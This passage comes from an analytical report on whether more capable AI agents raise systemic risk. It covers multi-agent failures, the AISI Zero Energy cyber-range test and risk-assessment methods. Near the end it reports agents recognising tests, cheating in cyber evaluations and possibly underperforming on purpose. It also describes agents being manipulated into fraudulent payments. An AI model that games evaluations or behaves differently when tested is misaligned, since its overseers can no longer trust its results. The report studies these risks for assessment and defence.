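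But capability did not make the AI groups good at recovering. In 15 of the 16 groups in the human experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs people liked independently. In the AI groups, later choices moved in either direction, and the average change was close to zero when influence was strong.

These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. The seven models in the trading scenarios could not see each other's answers, so their correlation came from responding to the same facts in similar ways. The song agents, however, could copy. Better models may therefore be less likely to pass errors along in a cascade, but more likely to fail at the same time for the same reason. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments used different tasks and models.

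### Competing for a scarce resource

Acting alike causes a different problem when agents compete for something limited, such as electric car chargers. The main experiment in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) did not test whether larger models make this problem worse, although the title suggests that they do. It used seven agents built on very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. "Intelligence" in the experiment meant using a mix of models, letting agents adjust to their results, and letting them sense which other agents behaved like them.

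In each round, every agent decided whether to use the resource. The more sophisticated groups overloaded it more often than the simplest group when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, but almost never when it had more room. With all three features, the agents usually split into two opposing subgroups of three, plus one loner. The result reverses near the halfway point because three agents acting together fit into four places but not into two.

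With one place for seven agents, the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. In the simplest group, each agent effectively flipped a biased coin and tried one time in seven, which produces overload in about 26% of rounds. That comparison favours the simple group, because Johnson had set its coin to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know. The sophisticated groups succeeded when places were plentiful, but the agents that could sense each other used only three or four places on average even when more were free.

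Mori and Johnson (2026) compared model sizes in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. With four agents competing for two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with an expected 31.25% if each agent flipped a fair coin. But the runs also differed in how much randomness the agents used and which personalities they were given, so size may not explain the gap. In a separate test, changing only the personality instructions raised the overload rate from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones.

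Experiments on cooperation don't show a consistent effect of capability either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. Across eight models, capability was almost unrelated to cooperation. More recent models did better in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), where Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the standard game-theory prediction in most two-player games. Two-player results are less informative about larger groups. In Huynh and Han's *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents using different models had to reach a shared savings target, and one agent's shortfall in the last round could make the whole group fail.

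### Better rules or a better model?

A company whose agents work badly together could buy a stronger model or change how the agents share information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares these two options. Its "institutions" are rules about which agent sees what, which reports the group accepts, and how the group keeps and presents its shared record.

In one puzzle, a group of four agents needed 16 clues to identify the right answer out of 12. One set of rules divided the clues among the agents, checked each agent's report against the clues that agent had seen, and put the valid reports in a shared table. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters using these rules beat a 70-billion-parameter model without them by 58 percentage points, although both systems made the same number of model calls. The larger model could reason better, but it didn't receive all the clues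 it needed.

In another test, several agents repeated the same wrong clue. Asking a model to think again or take a vote did not help, because the additional opinions all had the same source. Checking every claim against the original record put the smaller model 68 points ahead of the larger one.

The rules helped only if they fixed the actual problem. When the rules left out some clues, the smaller model's accuracy on the puzzle could be as low as 26%. In a simulation where some agents had a reason to lie, inspecting 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which beat a group of more capable agents without inspections. Penalties had no effect when the inspectors couldn't tell whether a report was false. But the lying agents were simple programs. When Han used real language models as reporters, they made no false reports in 2,400 decisions, so the test provides little evidence of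 how models respond to audits.

Some strong models did not need the rules. On three kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with working rules than with broken ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better, and DeepSeek V3.2 did much better. These models had all the raw information and could sort it out themselves. The result probably would not hold where information is missing or nobody can check it.

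By contrast, the shopping harness in the *CAVEAT* tests helped the strong model far more than the weak one. This is probably because Han's rules handled part of the task for the model, while the shopping harness left more of it to the model. A better model can therefore make one safeguard redundant and another more effective.

### When fewer errors per action mean more errors in total

The five factors of harm can combine these effects. Suppose a company's agent carries out 10,000 actions a month with an error rate of 2%, and checks catch 90% of the errors. The company then buys a better model, which makes errors in only 0.5% of actions, and gives it ten times as much work. The result depends on the checks:

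| | Actions | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Better model, overstretched checks | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Better model, improved checks | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 97% | 15 |

In the second row, each action is half as likely to cause an uncaught error as before, yet five times as many errors escape. Whether the total rises or falls depends on the product of five ratios:

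*new harm ÷ old harm = ratio of actions × ratio of error rates × ratio of shares missed × ratio of spread × ratio of damage*

Harm falls if this product is below 1. Here the number of actions rises tenfold and the error rate falls to a quarter, so there are 2.5 times as many errors. If spread and damage stay the same, the checks must catch more than 96% of errors, instead of 90%, for harm to fall. If the company can't improve its checks beyond 90%, it can give the better model up to four times the old workload without increasing total harm.

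The comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the extra 90,000 tasks. If clerks already did them and 0.2% of their actions led to an uncaught error, the old total was 180 + 20 = 200 errors. Replacing the clerks would then halve the total, even with the overstretched checks. If nobody did those tasks before, both the extra errors and the benefits are new.

Each error can do more damage when a company trusts a better agent with larger decisions. Suppose the old agent could approve payments of up to €1,000 and the new one can approve up to €10,000. If uncaught errors fall from 20 to 15, the worst-case loss still rises from €20,000 to €150,000.

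As with agents that share a memory store, the average may not show the risk that many will fail together. If 100 companies make the same upgrade and improve their checks, escaped errors fall from 2,000 a month to 1,500. Those errors may be manageable if they are spread over many days and kinds of task. But if the companies' agents all rely on the same false report, hundreds could occur in one morning.

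### Using capability for defence

People missed most of the errors in the oversight experiments, so a catch rate of 97% would probably require automated checks, which better models can improve. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with about 14% for human testers. But an AI checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the agent. Ross and colleagues found that different models' errors in trading became more alike as capability rose. If that also happens elsewhere, finding a sufficiently different checker may get harder just as companies come to rely on one.

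Attackers can use the same models. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 2% succeed, they cause 20 breaches. If better models let them make 5,000 attempts, defenders must push the success rate below 0.4% to reduce the number of breaches. Defenders can use AI to look for flaws in their own software before attackers do, but finding flaws faster does little to protect servers that nobody updates. Fixes can be slow to reach the machines that need them, as happened with PHP.

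## How can the systemic risk of a deployment be assessed?

No single method can measure the systemic risk of a deployment. Tests can show what a model is able to do, and an analysis of the surrounding system can show how people might lose control of it. But putting a probability on widespread harm takes assumptions that nobody can yet check well. Companies and regulators therefore have to combine several methods:

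| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A model, its tools and a set of tasks | How often the model succeeds | Leaves out much of the real deployment |
| Hazard analysis (STPA) | A map of who controls what, and what they can observe | Unsafe actions and rules to prevent them | Gives no probabilities and depends on the analysts |
| Fault and event trees | Chains of events with a probability for each step | The probability of a loss | Can miss shared causes and unexpected routes |
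| Safety case | A safety claim and the evidence for it | An argument that others can challenge | Can be one-sided or out of date |
| Simulation | Rules for how many agents behave and connect | A range of outcomes for the whole system | Real agents may not follow the rules |
| Expert elicitation | Specialists' judgements | Estimated probabilities and priorities | Experts can share the same bias |

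*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) recommends evaluating AI at three levels: what it can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, evaluators would test how often a model states falsehoods, whether readers believe them, and whether trust in shared sources falls. At the time, most safety evaluation covered only the first level.

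### What does a capability test leave out?

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test in which AI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike an easier network used in April, Zero Energy had no planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The models started without login details on a connected computer. To succeed, they had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

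| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) was the time of the fastest run. In April, the first model to complete the easier network succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

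Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But several of those conditions made the attack easier than it would normally be:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to attacks.
- A setup error let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect.
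- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help might improve them.

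To estimate the risk to a real company, an assessor would need more information. One simple way to break down the chance that an attack succeeds is:

*chance of success = chance of getting past the model's safeguards × chance of gaining a first foothold × chance of avoiding the defenders × chance that the model can then complete the attack*

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The AISI test measured something close to the last factor, which was near 1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That result is consistent with an attack succeeding about 12.5% of the time, if each of the other three factors is 50%, or about 0.1% of the time, if each is 10%.

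The result still matters to a company deciding how to protect itself. When the last factor was near zero, weak defences elsewhere made little difference to this kind of attack. A company with a similar network can no longer count on the attack being too difficult for a model.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity also measures capability. A model can reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The rating does not measure how likely an attack is once safeguards and defenders are in place.

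Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded on Zero Energy, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, called "Elite". Both solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for an AI system.

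### Hazard analysis of an agent that pays suppliers

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers that tests of separate parts miss. It treats accidents as failures of control, in which someone or something takes an unsafe action, often based on a wrong understanding of the situation. Suppose the insurer uses the five steps described in *RL-STPA* (2026) to examine an agent that reads and pays invoices from garages and other suppliers.

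**Step 1: Define the losses and hazards.** The insurer could lose money, suppliers could run out of cash, and customers could wait longer for repairs. Three hazards, or states of the system, could lead to these losses:

- The agent sends a payment to an account that the supplier does not control.
- The agent pays more than the insurer owes.
- A valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date.

A fraudulent email is not on this list, because the insurer can't control whether one arrives. The analysis assumes that it will.

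**Step 2: Map the controls and feedback.** The map shows who can change what, and how they learn the result:

| Controller | What it can do | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Set the agent's limits or suspend it | Weekly payment totals |
| Agent | Choose the amount, account and time of each payment | Invoices, the supplier register and bank confirmations |
| Clerk | Approve or refuse payments above €10,000 | The agent's payment request |
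| Bank | Carry out or reject a transfer | Account numbers and available funds |

**Step 3: Find the unsafe actions.** Analysts take each action and ask how it could cause a hazard. For the agent's action "pay an invoice", the standard four questions give:

| Question | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Could taking the action be unsafe? | The agent pays an account number from a fraudulent email |
| Could failing to take it be unsafe? | The agent rejects a valid invoice in an unfamiliar format and tells nobody |
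| Could the timing or order be wrong? | The agent pays before anyone confirms that the garage did the repair |
| Could it stop too soon or go on too long? | The agent keeps retrying a slow transfer and pays three times |

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a similar six-question checklist and finds that language models were good at working through it.

**Step 4 is to explain why each unsafe action could happen.** In the fraud case, the bank confirms that the money reached the account, but not that the account belongs to the garage. The agent therefore gets the same message whether it has paid the garage or a thief. The finance manager sees a normal total, because the amount was right. The garage notices the missing money a month later and complains to customer service, which has no procedure for passing this feedback to the finance team, who can stop the payments.

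Dobbe identifies a similar gap in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system helped select people for investigation, but its designers had not considered how a false accusation would affect a family. Dobbe argues that if they had, they would have required a proper way for families to contest the decision.

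**Step 5: Set rules that prevent the unsafe actions.** The insurer could require staff to phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before the agent first pays a new account. A complaint about a missing payment could automatically suspend further payments to that account. The software could also block a retry until the bank confirms that the earlier transfer failed.

An assessment of systemic risk has to cover the company that supplies the agent as well as the company that uses it. Suppose this vendor sends an update to 300 customers on the same day, and the update makes the agent misread a common invoice format. Each customer sees a few wrong payments, and nobody adds them up. The vendor needs its customers to report wrong payments, and it should send each update to a small group of customers first.

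STPA can find such problems before any part has failed, but it takes a lot of work, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) acknowledges. The results also depend on the analysts' opinions, according to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). STPA does not estimate how likely each unsafe action is, so the insurer may not be able to tell from a long list what to fix first.

The map can also go out of date while the agents are running. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that an analysis must cover groups of agents acting together, stored memory, and tasks agents pass to each other. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities. Following that rule requires good capability tests, so STPA cannot replace them.

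### A shorter check for many agents

A company with hundreds of agents may not have time for a full STPA of each one. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a quicker method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. In this framework, a "capability" is an action that an agent can take by itself with its tools, such as making payments or running code.

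Their method builds a list of risks, called a risk register, by combining three things:

1. An element of the system, such as its memory, its access controls or its ability to make payments.
2. A way of failing: the agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks.
3. A type of harm, such as a data leak or fraud.

For the payment agent, one entry might be "an outsider tricks the agent into paying a false supplier". Each entry comes with recommended controls, and agents that can do more get closer scrutiny. The framework's 20 elements, three ways of failing and nine types of harm give 540 combinations, many of which make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support.

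That keeps the register manageable, but it could exclude a new kind of failure. A register that treats each agent separately may also miss the danger of 300 companies receiving the same faulty update. The register is more useful for deciding which agents need a closer look than for showing that a deployment is safe.

### Putting probabilities on chains of events

A fault tree works backwards from a bad outcome, such as a thief receiving money, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a trigger, such as a fraudulent invoice, through each safeguard. Analysts multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen.

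Suppose the insurer receives 100 fraudulent invoices a year. The agent accepts 10% of them, a clerk misses half of those, and the bank can't recover the money in 80% of the remaining cases. The expected number of losses is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 a year. The insurer can use this calculation to compare safeguards. For example, training that halved the clerk's miss rate would prevent two losses a year.

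The calculation goes wrong if the safeguards have a shared weakness. Suppose the agent and the clerk both rely on the supplier register, and in 5% of cases the thief has altered it so that both always approve the payment. In the other 95%, they do as well as before. The share that gets past both is then:

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0975*

This is 9.75%, up from 5%. The altered register affects only one fraud in 20, but it raises the expected losses from 4 to 7.8 a year.

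Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often accept a manufacturer's low failure estimate without checking it, and that such estimates assume proper maintenance. An organisation could likewise accept a vendor's claim that its fraud filter catches 99% of false invoices, even if the vendor tested an older version or easier cases. Probabilities are most useful for common events with good records, such as ordinary invoice fraud. There may be no useful record for rarer events, such as an update that misdirects payments at 300 companies.

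### Safety cases

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The argument starts with a main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Engineers in defence and aerospace often draw the argument as a diagram.

The insurer's main claim might be that the agent can safely pay invoices of up to €10,000 without approval. The insurer would need to show that the agent cannot pay an unconfirmed account, that software catches duplicate payments, and that staff can stop the agent within ten minutes. A practice drill would be evidence for the last claim. A case about systemic risk would also have to cover what happens if every customer's agent fails on the same day.

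The argument in a safety case may need to change as models improve. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. That argument would be hard to make for GPT-6.2 Astra after the Zero Energy test, so its developer has to show that safeguards prevent people from misusing the ability. AISI published an example of this second kind of argument in 2025.

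The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may overlook evidence against it. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety paperwork can become a ritual with no clear effect on risk. An independent reviewer could help by trying to disprove each claim. The case should also list changes that would make it invalid, such as a new model or a higher payment limit.

### Simulating many agents

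Researchers can use simulations to study failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. For the faulty update, they could model 300 companies, their suppliers and each supplier's cash reserves. They could then misdirect 5% of payments and see how many suppliers run out of money before anyone corrects the error. Repeating this with different assumptions would show whether faster repair or larger reserves help more.

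A risk assessment is only as reliable as its assumptions. In the earlier cascade example, a small rise in the chance of accepting an error greatly increased the expected total. Few companies know that chance accurately enough for their own systems.

Researchers also need many runs to find rare outcomes. If a collapse happens in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will not show it. Researchers can run simple programs thousands of times, but these programs may not behave like real AI agents. Simulations that use actual language models are more realistic but need more computing power. Either kind is more convincing if it reproduces a past failure that researchers did not use to build it.

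### What 272 experts expect

When there is little data, researchers can ask experts for estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

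The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years and judged the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average estimated chance of catastrophe for five of the risks:

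| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition leading to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or higher.

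The figures for dangerous capabilities and unsafe competition both fell by about 10 percentage points, but competition started lower, so its relative fall, calculated here from the rounded figures, was larger. This does not show that competition is easier to fix, because the experts were not asked which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies.

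These percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, not how accurate that average is. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. People who are especially worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

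The figures also can't be added up, because the experts did not estimate how much the risks overlap. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. If they all came from the same event, that chance would be no higher than the largest single estimate, about 12%.

The study is more useful for setting priorities than for deciding whether one deployment is safe. Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, which could help regulators choose where to look first. The insurer could use the same method with its own fraud, security and finance staff. Their disagreements might show the insurer which facts to check, even if their average estimate is poor.

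### Separating the effects of capability and safeguards

To learn whether better models raise or lower risk, researchers need to vary the model and the safeguards separately. They could give several generations of models the same payment tasks in a copy of the insurer's system, using each model with both weak and strong safeguards. Some invoices would be fraudulent or contain mistakes. These invented results show why every combination matters:

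| Losses per 10,000 tasks | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | €40,000 | €10,000 |
| Newer model | €60,000 | €4,000 |

The newer model increases losses by €20,000 with weak safeguards but reduces them by €6,000 with strong ones. Testing with only one safeguard setting would therefore be misleading about the other. Averaging the two results would make the newer model look worse, although it is the better choice for a company with strong safeguards.

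The experiment should have two parts. In one, every model gets the same workload, which shows whether a better model makes the same work safer. In the other, managers decide how much work and authority to give each model, since they may trust a better one with more.

Such experiments need to be large. If an older model causes a loss in 0.1% of tasks and a newer one in 0.05%, researchers need about 47,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the difference depends on safeguards would usually take more tasks.

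### Comparing upgraded sites with others

A staggered roll-out can provide evidence from real work. A company with 20 offices could upgrade them in random order over ten months and use the offices still waiting as a comparison. Suppose losses at upgraded offices fall from €20,000 to €18,000 a month, while losses at the others fall from €20,000 to €12,000 because of a new bank check. The estimated effect of the upgrade is:

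*(18,000 − 20,000) − (12,000 − 20,000) = +€6,000 a month*

A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the upgrade look helpful. In fact, losses at the upgraded offices were €6,000 higher than expected.

This comparison is harder to make for systemic risk because harm can spread between offices. An upgraded office may send errors to one that still uses the older model, or thieves may move to offices with the older model. Closely connected offices or companies should therefore be upgraded together, and researchers should also track losses at their suppliers and customers. Some problems may appear only when most companies use the new model, so good early results would not rule them out.

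### Measuring incidents in context

Incident records would be more useful if companies also counted consequential actions, such as payments and changes to customer records. They should record how serious each incident was, how long repair took, and how many organisations it affected. In an invented example:

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 1 million | 4 million |
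| Incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Incidents per million actions | 50 | 25 |
| Average loss per incident | €1,000 | €800 |
| Median time to repair | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Most companies affected by one incident | 1 | 60 |

Each action has become safer, and repair is faster. But total losses have risen from €50,000 to €80,000, and one incident reached 60 companies. Someone who looked only at the incident rate would miss the growing systemic risk. To compare the two periods, companies would also need to keep their methods of detecting incidents the same, or estimate how much they had changed.

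These results would count for each answer:

| Evidence | Capability lowers risk | Capability raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with several models and safeguards | Newer models cause less total harm at every safeguard setting, even when managers choose the workload | Newer models cause more total harm, even with strong safeguards |
| Staggered roll-out | Losses fall among upgraded groups and their partners, relative to groups still waiting | Losses rise among upgraded groups or their partners |
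| Incident records | Total harm falls and fewer companies fail together | Total harm rises or more companies fail together |
| Repair records | Staff repair serious failures faster and more completely | Failures take longer to repair or leave more permanent damage |

The results may be mixed. If better models reduce harm only when safeguards are strong, their effect depends on the deployment. If they reduce everyday losses but make many companies fail together more often, they raise systemic risk while lowering ordinary risk.

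### Why this evidence is hard to get

Catastrophes are too rare to measure directly. If the yearly chance of one is constant, ten years without a catastrophe would give 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 catastrophe-free years. Researchers can study near misses instead, such as cases in which two of three safeguards failed. But the third safeguard may share a weakness with the others, so near misses can't give a precise probability of disaster.

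AI products also change faster than long studies can follow. During a one-year roll-out, the vendor might replace the model twice while the insurer raises its payment limit. Researchers could still learn something if the company recorded the model, safeguards and permissions in use for each action. They could also repeat a fixed set of tasks after every change.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and identified a human operator, despite measures meant to hide such information. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and deliberate underperformance can hide a dangerous ability.

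This could distort comparisons between model generations. Suppose two models each behave harmfully in 1% of real tasks but only 0.1% of tasks they recognise as tests. The older model recognises 10% of tests, so it behaves harmfully in 0.91% of all tests. The newer one recognises 90%, which lowers its rate to 0.19%. The newer model would look almost five times safer, although both behave harmfully equally often in real use. Comparing test results with deployment records could expose the distortion, if monitors catch the same share of harmful behaviour from both models.

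Those records are often confidential. Companies may not want to reveal their losses, security weaknesses or suppliers, and outside researchers can't find a shared fault if each company keeps its data to itself. A regulator could confidentially collect standard data on consequential actions, incidents, losses, repair times, model versions and main suppliers. With data from all 300 customers, it could see that the same update had caused a few wrong payments at each one.
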